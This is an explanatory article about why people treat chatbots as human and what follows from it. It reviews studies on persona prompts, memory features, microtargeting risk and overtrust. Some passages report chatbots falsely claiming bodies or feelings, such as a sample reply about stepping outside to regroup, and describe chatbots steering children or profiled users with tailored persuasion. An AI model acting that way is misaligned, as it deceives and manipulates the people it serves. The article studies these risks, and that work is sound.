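# Risks of treating chatbots as human: unrealistic expectations, loss of privacy and personally targeted persuasion

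## What are anthropomorphism, persona prompts and microtargeting?

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as understanding, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People do this with pets, dolls, storms and gods, and also with chatbots, which are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Chatbots have reached a very large public since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Critics link anthropomorphism to three harms: users may misjudge what a chatbot knows or feels, they may tell it private things, and whoever holds that information may use it to persuade them with messages tailored to the individual, a practice called microtargeting.

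### How a chatbot produces text

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on a huge body of text to estimate which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. Software feeds the network the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every candidate, and the software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a three-word answer is therefore the product `p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × p(w3 | w1, w2)`, where the bar means "given". The answer depends only on the trained network, the text it is given (the prompt) and some chance in picking each word.

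The company that runs a chatbot puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. *Anthropomorphization of AI* (Deshpande, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that enters "You are a pediatrician" there to make a general-purpose model play a doctor, without changing the network.

Memory also works through the prompt. The network retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so software has to store notes about the user and copy them into the prompt. The security blog post *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (Embrace The Red, 2025) found ChatGPT's saved memories, each with a timestamp, in a section of the system prompt. OpenAI similarly says of its chat-history feature that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones".

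According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory took notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that writes notes from past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole feature on that process. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help with the Singapore trip. Without memory, ChatGPT produced a standard tourist itinerary, but with memory it produced one built around wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. Memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

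*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a 2026 study of ChatGPT's memory, found that ChatGPT created 96% of memory entries without a direct command from the participant. The researchers identified commands by looking for explicit wording, so they may have missed some oddly phrased requests, but hardly enough to change the overall result.

### Attribution, design and error

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties to a system "whether or not such capacities are warranted" by its architecture or behaviour. In ordinary speech, by contrast, the word already implies a mistake. A vegetarian who says that ChatGPT remembers her diet is right in a functional sense, because a stored note enters the prompt and changes the answer. If she adds that ChatGPT cares what she eats, she needs a different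 kind of evidence. The paper likewise considers each capacity separately. Talk of goals, memory or inference may describe well enough what a system does, while claims about understanding or consciousness need a separate argument. A survey in which many users credit a chatbot with understanding therefore measures anthropomorphism, but does not by itself show that those users are mistaken.

Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, use the term anthropomimesis for human-like design, which is a property of the product. They distinguish it from anthropomorphism by who is responsible, since developers build in human-like features while users perceive human qualities. More of one usually brings more of the other, but not always. People anthropomorphise machines with hardly any human features, and a machine with overdone human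 features may strike them as fake. Axelsson and Shevlin would hold the designer responsible when people attribute human qualities to a machine because of aggressively human-like design, and would put more responsibility on the user when the attribution is idiosyncratic. Even then, the designer may still be responsible if the users are children or cognitively impaired people.

Human-like cues include a name, a voice, emojis, the pronoun "I" and phrases like "I understand". Which of them lead people to attribute human qualities to a chatbot is an empirical question. Researchers have not always distinguished the cues from the attribution. Axelsson and Shevlin cite a review of 57 robot studies that used seven different definitions of anthropomorphism, though the most common practice was to give no definition. The literature on chatbots is somewhat more consistent. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues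 (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, reviewed 22 ethically oriented studies and found that they largely agree on attribution as the core of the definition but differ substantially in how they make it measurable.

### ELIZA

The standard cautionary tale is *ELIZA*, a program described by Weizenbaum (1966) that replied to typed sentences by rule. It scanned a sentence for keywords, split it up using a template and put one of the pieces into a stock reply. For "It seems that you hate me", the template matched "you" with "me" somewhere after it. The program took the text between them and printed "What makes you think I hate you". Any other verb would have worked as well as "hate", because the procedure didn't depend on what the word meant.

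The main scripts imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients mostly by repeating their own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can plausibly appear to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum wrote that the knowledge and insight behind the reply are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

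Berry and Ciston (2024), who study the history of ELIZA, have collected Weizenbaum's accounts of how his secretary reacted to the program. She had watched him build it over a long period and knew it was a machine. When she asked to try it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 Weizenbaum had concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

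One anecdote is weak evidence for that conclusion. The secretary may simply have wanted privacy from her employer while she typed something personal, whatever she thought of the machine. Berry and Ciston also warn that later writers have tended to merge her with the "young lady" in Weizenbaum's published dialogue, which survives in several differing versions.

The term "ELIZA effect" is still used for reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanism justifies, so it covers only mistaken anthropomorphism. The mistake was easy to establish with ELIZA because anyone could read its rules. Axelsson and Shevlin, following Shevlin's earlier work, class ELIZA as "weak" human-like design because the likeness is confined to the surface. They class ChatGPT as "robust" because it resembles human cognition and behaviour much more closely. An attribution that was plainly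 wrong about ELIZA may need investigation when it is made about ChatGPT.

### Agency and experience

People seem to treat having a mind as more than one thing. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys in which respondents compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a dog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more. A factor analysis, which looks for capacities whose ratings rise and fall together, yielded two groups, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and six other capacities. Agency consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God, for instance, scored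 high on agency and low on experience.

The two dimensions were also linked to different moral judgements. Views on how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) called it premature to conclude that there are two dimensions, agency and experience. The abstract on MindBlog (2017) reports that their four studies found three groups of capacities, those of the body, the heart and the mind, each including some agency and some experience. Part of the disagreement may come from method, since Gray and colleagues used average ratings of 13 very different characters, which show how the characters differ more than how people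 divide up mental life.

The simpler scheme is still useful for chatbots because it separates two ways of expecting too much, which need not occur in the same person. A user who overrates a chatbot's agency may trust its judgement on a tax question, while one who overrates its capacity for experience may believe that it misses them.

### Two things called a persona

A persona, in the language-model literature, may be a character for the model to play or a description of the person it serves. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, sort the field along this line. In role-playing the persona belongs to the model, and in personalisation it belongs to the user. A role-playing prompt might read:

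```
You are Dr. Moreno, a warm and patient pediatrician.
Answer parents' questions the way Dr. Moreno would.
```

And a personalisation prompt:

```
The user is a vegetarian who lives near San Francisco and hates crowded restaurants.
Take this into account when you recommend places to eat.
```

Role-playing instructions and descriptions of the user are both a few lines of text in the same place, and one system can use both, as a companion chatbot with a name and a file on its user does. Below, "persona prompt" means the role-playing text and "user profile" means the description of the user. One hybrid, the survey-derived persona, matters for privacy. Like the Moreno prompt, it tells the model to answer as someone, but that person is real and the prompt contains their answers to a questionnaire.

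Some early work treated personalisation and anthropomorphism as the same thing. Deshpande and colleagues called customised and personalised models "anthropomorphized", while granting that the words are not strictly interchangeable. This usage obscures a difference that an experiment would have to isolate. A model can adapt to a detailed user profile while writing impersonal prose, and a chatbot with a name and a sense of humour can treat every user alike.

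### Personalisation and microtargeting

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) expresses personalisation as an extra term in the formula for the next word. An ordinary model computes `p(w_t | w_<t)`, the probability of a word given the words before it. A personalised model computes `p(w_t | w_<t, U_i)`, where `U_i` stands for user *i*. Developers can add this term by putting a few lines in the prompt, training the network further on one user's ratings, or adding a component that looks up personal records when they are relevant to a question. The data may come from what users state or from what the system infers from the way they write. Kirk and colleagues do not assume that the result is good for the user, or that the user would endorse it on reflection.

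Microtargeting is the use of personal data to choose or write persuasive messages for individuals or small groups. Technically, it can be the same operation as personalizing a chatbot's answers, but the aim is that of an advertiser, a political party or a fraudster, and may or may not suit the recipient. The note about the vegetarian near San Francisco helps a chatbot find her a restaurant, but it would also help somebody sell her something or present a farming referendum to her as a question of animal welfare. A campaign can match people to ready-made messages or have a language model write a new one for each person.

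### From human-likeness to persuasion, link by link

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) brought the three worries together early, in a taxonomy of the possible benefits and risks of personalised models. It predates ChatGPT's memory, which the 2024 revision opens with. The taxonomy draws on existing lists of AI risks, research into training with human feedback, and analogies with recommender systems, social media and targeted advertising. Many benefits are paired with a matching risk, such as "Empathy and Companionship" with "Anthropomorphism". The 2023 paper presents the taxonomy as a "V1" that will need revision, and the 2024 version does not rank the entries by probability or severity. The taxonomy identifies possible harms but does not show that they occur.

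Four of the eleven risks (anthropomorphism, privacy, profiling and malicious use) together form an argument. Personalised, human-like systems encourage attachment, attached users disclose more, their disclosures go into a profile, and somebody uses the profile to persuade them. Kirk and colleagues do not present the risks as a single chain, and each step is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true.

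As evidence of attachment, they cite users of Replika and Character.AI, two services that offer customisable companions, who were reportedly "falling in love" with their chatbots. These reports show that attachment occurs, but not how common it is or what causes it, since people who sign up for a companion may already want companionship. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more and less human-like versions of the same system.

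The evidence for the step to disclosure is a study by Kronemann and colleagues, in which personalisation raised consumers' intention to reveal personal information to a digital assistant. As Kirk and colleagues report it, the study links personalisation directly to intention, without attachment in between, and people who intend to disclose information may not do so. People might also confide in a chatbot for the opposite reason, that they are sure no person is listening.

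Personalisation needs user data, so disclosures feed profiles almost by definition. It is unclear how accurate those profiles are. Kirk and colleagues cite a system that took the remark "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence, and they doubt that such inferences capture anyone's values. Profiling also does not depend on the earlier steps. A user who feels nothing for ChatGPT but has connected a Gmail account may supply more material than a lonely one who chats every night.

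The taxonomy's case for persuasion risk is based on experience with targeted advertising and the worry that disinformation or fraud could exploit intimate knowledge of a person's weak points. Deshpande and colleagues describe a simpler method that doesn't require users to reveal personal information. A chatbot given a personality like that of its audience, such as schoolchildren, could gain their trust and steer them towards certain products. They support this with marketing studies of brands and mascots. Neither paper tests whether a message written for one particular person persuades that person better than the best general message from the same model. Without that comparison, we don't know how much personal data adds to the model's general ability to write persuasively.

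## Why do people attribute human traits to chatbots?

People anthropomorphise in some situations but not others. For example, someone may plead with a car that won't start but never think of a working car as having a character. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed a widely cited theory of when people do this. The theory has one cognitive factor, the availability of knowledge about humans, and two motives, the wish to predict how things will behave and the wish for company.

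### Knowledge, prediction and company

People know firsthand what it is like to be human and have long experience of other people. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, which applies the theory to children's use of voice assistants, describes this knowledge as the basis on which people infer others' mental states. Epley and colleagues expect people to anthropomorphize more when this knowledge comes easily to mind and seems to apply. Eyes or a voice can trigger anthropomorphism, according to *Are you looking at me*, a Chicago Booth article on Epley's research.

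The wish to predict, which the theory calls effectance motivation, is a desire to understand one's surroundings and deal with them competently. Crediting an erratic device with moods or aims gives its owner some way to anticipate what it will do. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that participants in a study by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues anthropomorphised gadgets described as unpredictable significantly more than those described as predictable. People seem likely to do the same with chatbots, since the same question can produce a different answer each time and few users could say why.

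The wish for company, or sociality motivation, should lead people who lack human connection to look for it elsewhere. The theory therefore predicts that a lonely person will anthropomorphise a given chatbot more than a well-connected person. The experiments described below do not test this, because they vary the chatbot or what people hear about it, not how lonely the users are.

### Social habits without belief

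Older research suggests that people can treat a machine socially without attributing human traits to it. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues repeated experiments on how people treat each other, replacing one person with a computer. In one study, participants rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. CSLI Publications, the publisher of Reeves and Nass's book *The Media Equation*, also lists the finding that people treat computers with female voices differently from those with male voices.

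Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed these experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". By "mindlessly" they mean out of habit. A cue such as a voice sets off a familiar social routine, and the person doesn't consider whether it suits a machine. Nass and Moon reject anthropomorphism as an explanation of the results. For example, people judged the same kind of content to be better on a "specialist" television set than on a "generalist" one, and it is hard to believe they thought the set had expertise.

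Researchers sum up this position with the slogan "computers are social actors". The publisher's description goes further and calls interactions with computers "identical to real social relationships". The experiments can't support that claim, because a polite answer on a questionnaire is only a small part of a relationship.

### Two explanations of one exchange

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample exchange that shows how the two accounts differ. A user writes that parties make them anxious and asks how the chatbot handles situations that make it uncomfortable. The chatbot replies that it understands, that deep breaths have helped it, and that it sometimes steps outside for a few minutes to regroup. It then asks what has worked for the user. Suppose the user thanks it and answers.

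Suppose a user who dreads parties asks a chatbot for advice, and its reply mentions breathing and nerves. According to the three-factor theory, this reply brings knowledge about humans to mind, and that knowledge seems to fit because a sympathetic friend might write the same thing. The user can also make sense of the advice by assuming that it comes from experience. Finally, someone who dreads parties may lack company. Together, these three factors would lead the user to believe, to some degree, that the chatbot understands them.

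If Nass and Moon are right, people can treat a chatbot as human without believing that it is. They would answer its questions and thank it for its help out of habit, because they follow these social rules with other people. The same users might readily say that the chatbot has never been to a party.

Both explanations may hold for the same person at different moments. But we cannot tell from a polite reply which one applies, so counting how often people say "please" to ChatGPT is a poor way to measure anthropomorphism.

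### A voice and the word "I"

The pronoun "I" is the cue that critics of chatbots most often want removed, and its effect is easy to test. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna et al., 2024) randomly assigned 2,165 US adults to four versions of a simulated chatbot. Each participant asked it 20 preset questions on topics such as medication, careers and cooking, and received prewritten answers. For half, the answers began "Here's what I found", and for the other half, "Here's what the system found". Within each half, some participants only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic female voice.

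Participants then rated the system from 1 to 5 on authenticity, humanism, awareness, realism and competence, for a maximum of 25. The voice raised the total by less than one point, and the pronoun had no effect on it. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for 1,530 US adults, who anthropomorphized the system more when it used speech but showed no overall effect of "I". Participants aged 18 to 26 gave consistently lower ratings than older generations, but the cues did not affect them differently.

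These results do not rule out an effect of first-person wording. Only the opening phrase differed, and Cohn and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored it after a few repetitions, whereas the voice continued through every answer. "Here's what I found" is also a stock phrase in search tools. The experiment did not test statements such as "I sometimes step outside to regroup", in which a chatbot uses "I" to claim a body and a social life.

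### Warmth and competence

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues varied the manner of a chatbot's whole replies. Their 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles, each had 18 interactions with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level, in every combination. For the other 57, the instructions varied its cognitive empathy (inferring what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second interaction.

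| Instruction raised from minimal to maximal | Change in rated human-likeness |
|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 |
| Competence | no significant effect |

More than three quarters of the gain for warmth, and at least nine tenths for the two kinds of empathy, came between the minimal and medium levels. Making a cold chatbot moderately friendly clearly made it seem more human, but the smaller gain from making it even friendlier was not statistically significant.

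Greater competence did not make the chatbot seem more human, perhaps because people already expect machines to be competent. Participants did notice the manipulation, rating the most competent version about three points higher on competence than the least competent one. They also trusted it far more, which affects whether people take its advice.

The two kinds of empathy are harder to interpret. The instruction to show cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of that quality by only 0.31 but their ratings of competence by 0.80, so they seem to have mostly perceived a more capable chatbot. The warmth instruction raised perceived affective empathy by 1.68. The experiment therefore shows that a generally caring manner makes a chatbot seem more human, but it separates the components of that manner less cleanly than their labels suggest. Kadambi and colleagues also write that friendliness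 without competence reduced perceived human-likeness, but their test for this interaction was not significant (p = 0.154).

Participants who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot about 0.7 points more human-like than those who discussed biology or US history. The researchers found this difference when they pooled the topics into personal and factual, but no comparison between individual topics remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

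### Calling the chatbot a companion

People also form ideas about chatbots from advertisements, news stories and friends. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested the effect of such messages with videos under five minutes long. Three groups each watched a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group watched no video. The three messages follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something by its mechanism, by its purpose, and as an agent with beliefs and goals.

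In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of computing rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The capacities fell into three groups, similar to the "mind", "heart" and "body" groups that Weisman, Dweck and Markman had found earlier.

| Capacities | After the companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (such as reasoning) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
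| Emotional (such as having intentions) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological (such as feeling tired) | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard. It also held in August 2025 with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities. The machine and tool videos did not measurably change beliefs about mental capacities, which suggests that a short explanation may not reduce them.

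Some of the effect may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, since they answered straight after a video with an obvious message. The belief was also fragile. In the second study, some people watched the companion video and then answered factual questions with a chatbot's help, some of which was wrong or self-contradictory. They gave lower cognitive ratings than people who had only watched that video (5.41 against 5.83). The choice of video also did not change how often participants accepted the chatbot's answers overall.

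### Measuring human-like behaviour over several turns

Ibrahim and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an automated test called AnthroBench to measure how human-like a model's replies are, because developers can't run a new experiment with people for every version. The test tracks 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, such as empathy or validating the user's feelings.

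The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight scenarios in friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, giving 960 openings. A second language model played the user for five turns in each conversation, so every tested model produced 4,800 replies. Three other models judged whether each reply contained a given behaviour, and the behaviour counted as present if two of the three agreed. The researchers identified first-person pronouns with a simple word count.

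The four models tested, all from 2024, had similar profiles. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Human-like behaviours were most frequent in the friendship and life-coaching scenarios. The opening questions were meant to draw out such behaviour, so the frequencies do not apply to ordinary use.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. Ibrahim and colleagues rightly conclude that a test with a single question would miss a lot. But this pattern can occur even if chatbots don't become more human-like as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour has the same probability `p` in every reply, the share of its first appearances that fall in the first of five replies is `p / (1 − (1 − p)^5)`. With `p` at 20%, that is about 30%, so the other 70% fall in later replies.

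Consecutive replies provide better evidence. A reply was more likely to contain human-like behaviour if the previous one did, especially for the rarer claims about bodies and inner states. The subject of the conversation may still explain part of this pattern, since a conversation that starts with childhood memories tends to stay on that subject.

To check whether the behaviours matter to real users, the researchers had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version was rated 4.00 on average and the second 3.25. This confirms that the behaviours together make a chatbot seem more human, but not which of the 14 are responsible, or whether users would notice the much smaller differences between commercial models.

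### Everyday moral questions

People may treat a chatbot as human just by asking it certain questions. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) imagine a man, Jason, who quarrels with his sister-in-law over the dirty T-shirt he wore to his nephew's birthday party and asks a chatbot who was wrong. They argue that Jason presupposes the chatbot can make a moral judgement, because people normally ask questions only of someone able to answer them. They add that moral judgement requires values that humans acquire by living in a society, so Jason attributes a human ability to the chatbot even if he never consciously thinks of it as human.

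Both premises are open to doubt. Jason may just want another perspective, or he may want to know what most people would say, which a model trained on a vast amount of human writing might estimate quite well. Philosophers who think a machine could make moral judgements would deny that the ability is exclusively human.

Ayad and Mitra tested how models respond to such requests by generating 690 questions about minor conflicts, modelled on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. They put the questions to GPT 4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Meta's Llama. No model refused or objected that it was in no position to judge. Gemini gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its replies, while the others more often discussed the conflict without saying who was at fault.

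The models were human-like in different ways. Gemini used the first person in 84% of replies and GPT 4.1 Mini in 12%, yet GPT 4.1 Mini scored highest for warmth and human-like style. A developer who judged tone by counting pronouns would have wrongly ranked Gemini above GPT 4.1 Mini. The experiments above suggest that tone affects users more than pronouns do.

Ayad and Mitra conclude that the models reinforce users' humanising assumptions, but the questions were simulated and no user read the replies. The study showed only that the models did not correct an assumption that Jason may or may not have made. Testing whether their answers strengthen it would require an experiment with people.

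### What training and product choices contribute

A language model learns human-like phrases from text that people wrote, in which "I" almost always refers to somebody with a body and a past. Developers rarely program these phrases in individually, but they do adjust the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the four models they studied had such similar profiles because companies use common post-training methods to suppress references to a family or a childhood and encourage friendliness. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after post-training.

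Signs that chatbots' human-like behaviour has been suppressed are easy to find. When *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) asked several OpenAI models directly about inner states, they often answered with a disclaimer, such as that they don't have feelings the way humans do. The paper also sorted human-like behaviour in ChatGPT's replies into 17 types, some of which show how hard it is to suppress such behaviour completely. For example, it counts "As an AI language model, I cannot promote or indulge" as a claim of autonomy. Under a classification this broad, even a chatbot's denial that it is human counts as human-like, because denying something takes a speaker.

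The effect of product choices is better established, because experimenters have made the same choices. Kadambi and colleagues changed how human a chatbot seemed by rewriting its hidden instructions, without changing the network. Crowdworkers who read dialogues from AnthroBench gave the simulated user, which was Gemini 1.5 Pro playing a person, 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness. They gave the chatbots, which included the same model in its usual role, an average of 3.47. Companies also choose how the product sounds and how they advertise it. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, points to informal first-person text and to synthetic voices engineered to sound human.

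### Treating a chatbot as human and believing that it is

Most of the numbers above come from questionnaires, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are framed. Ibrahim and colleagues used four questions about how human-like a system seems, and their participants gave even the less human-like chatbot 3.25 out of 5. Chen and colleagues asked about particular capacities, and the average rating for emotional ones stayed near the bottom of a seven-point scale, even after participants watched a video praising companionship. The studies differ in other ways too, but their results don't contradict each other. A person may give a chatbot the top rating for being human-like because its prose fits that description, without believing that anyone wrote it.

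Ibrahim and colleagues used an indirect measure called AnthroScore, which participants cannot easily adjust to please the researchers. Participants described their chatbot in a short paragraph, and a language model estimated how likely a human pronoun ("he" or "she") was, compared with "it", in place of the chatbot's name. At the median, a human pronoun was four times as likely as a non-human one for the more human-like version and three times as likely for the other. But a sentence like "It was kind and listened to me" will probably raise the score whatever the writer believes about the chatbot, because people mostly use those words about each other.

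People's behaviour towards a computer is also an ambiguous guide to what they believe about it, as the politeness experiments showed. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for the impression of a mind that fluent, responsive language gives. Knowing that the source is a computer may not be enough to stop people responding to that impression. Just as someone can see a face in a cloud without thinking that the cloud has one, a user may confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend while being sure that it has no mind.

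People who believe a chatbot has human traits should act on that belief even when it is to their disadvantage. For instance, a user might keep paying for a companion chatbot because they think deleting it would hurt it. Researchers would still need to question such users carefully, since people also cry over characters in novels. In the studies above, all of Kadambi and colleagues' participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and they still rated the warmer versions as more human.

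## What do users wrongly expect of a chatbot's knowledge and reliability?

An employer can learn a lot about a bookkeeper from one good answer. If she can explain a difficult point of tax law, she can almost certainly add up a column of receipts, because people learn addition first and keep using it. A language model's abilities need not come in that order, so the same inference may fail for a chatbot. The employer can make this mistake without believing that the chatbot has feelings or a mind, just by assuming that its abilities go together as a person's do.

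### Judging ability from a few answers

Suppose half the applicants for a bookkeeping job are competent and half are weak, and that they and a chatbot answer questions correctly at the following invented rates.

| | Difficult tax questions | Routine entries |
|---|---|---|
| Competent applicant | 80% | 98% |
| Weak applicant | 10% | 60% |
| Chatbot | 80% | 70% |

When an applicant gets one difficult question right, the probability that she is competent rises from 50% to `(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1)`, or 89%. The employer can then expect her to get `0.89 × 98% + 0.11 × 60%`, or about 94%, of routine entries right. If he normally stops checking people's work when he expects more than 90% of it to be right, he can reasonably stop checking hers. But if he reasons the same way about the chatbot, he will expect about six errors in every hundred entries, when it will actually make 30.

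A worse chatbot, one that also gets 70% of routine entries right but fails every difficult question, might do the employer less harm. After seeing it fail, he would estimate that it gets 67% of routine entries right and would keep checking them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this problem a mathematical form. Their "human generalisation function", `b(x | x', f)`, is a person's belief that model `f` will answer question `x` correctly after seeing its answer to another question, `x'`. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions. In ordinary use people choose the questions, partly on the strength of such beliefs, so the model's performance is

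`Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))`

where `h(x | f)` is the share of question `x` in the work that people give the model, and `t` is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model can answer correctly everything that a rival does and still perform worse, if people give it the wrong questions. The only exceptions are models that get everything right or everything wrong.

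The proof doesn't show that people actually choose badly, so the researchers also ran a survey. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and revised their estimate if they wished. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate. For example, seeing the model answer a question about a television sitcom correctly had little effect on how well respondents expected it to do arithmetic.

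The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. It estimated the probability of a change at 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Some of the conclusions respondents drew were reasonable but false. For example, those who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident about a plain arithmetic problem. Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic one wrong.

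Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with eight models' actual answers. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, if users act on any answer they think is more likely right than wrong. It matched them worst, at 0.379, if users demand 99% confidence, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence.

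That last gap is small, and the scores are more informative about what the models have in common. At the 99% setting, the formula weights a wrong answer 99 times as heavily as a right one, so the score is almost entirely people's average doubt that the model would correctly answer the questions it failed. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that people would have given either model, on average, a better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

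The survey asked only about language models, so it cannot show that respondents would have judged a person more accurately. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites more direct evidence from Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants projected human ideas of difficulty onto a model, where they did not apply. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are also old by now. People may still generalise much as they did in 2024, but the questions on which this misleads them have surely changed.

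### Whose advice people take

If users believe a chatbot has a mind, the effect on their trust may depend on which mental capacities they think it has. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for ten mental states linked to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten linked to experience, such as happiness and fear. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average ratings were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

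The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. When the answers differed, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts.

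People who believed ChatGPT was conscious did not take more of its advice, though they were more likely to say they trusted it in general. A survey of trust alone would not have shown this difference. The result may apply only to geography quizzes, since someone who wants advice about a divorce might value an adviser with feelings.

These are correlations, so one thing need not cause the other. A person who has found ChatGPT useful at work might call it intelligent and take its advice for that reason. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the companion video raised such ratings but did not increase viewers' acceptance of a chatbot's answers.

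A switching rate of 58% does not show overreliance either. The "ChatGPT" choices came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and 62% of those choices were right, about the same as for the participants. When two equally good judges disagree on a question with two options, each is right about half the time, so switching does not change accuracy on average, and accuracy stayed at 63%. Participants who expected ChatGPT to know populations better than they did were being reasonable, and their expectation failed only because the researchers had deceived them about the source.

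### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people accept a chatbot's wrong answers by controlling when it was wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using problems that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. Many people will think the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p.

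Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o while working on each problem. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked alone.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

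People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They also felt more confident than people who worked alone (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

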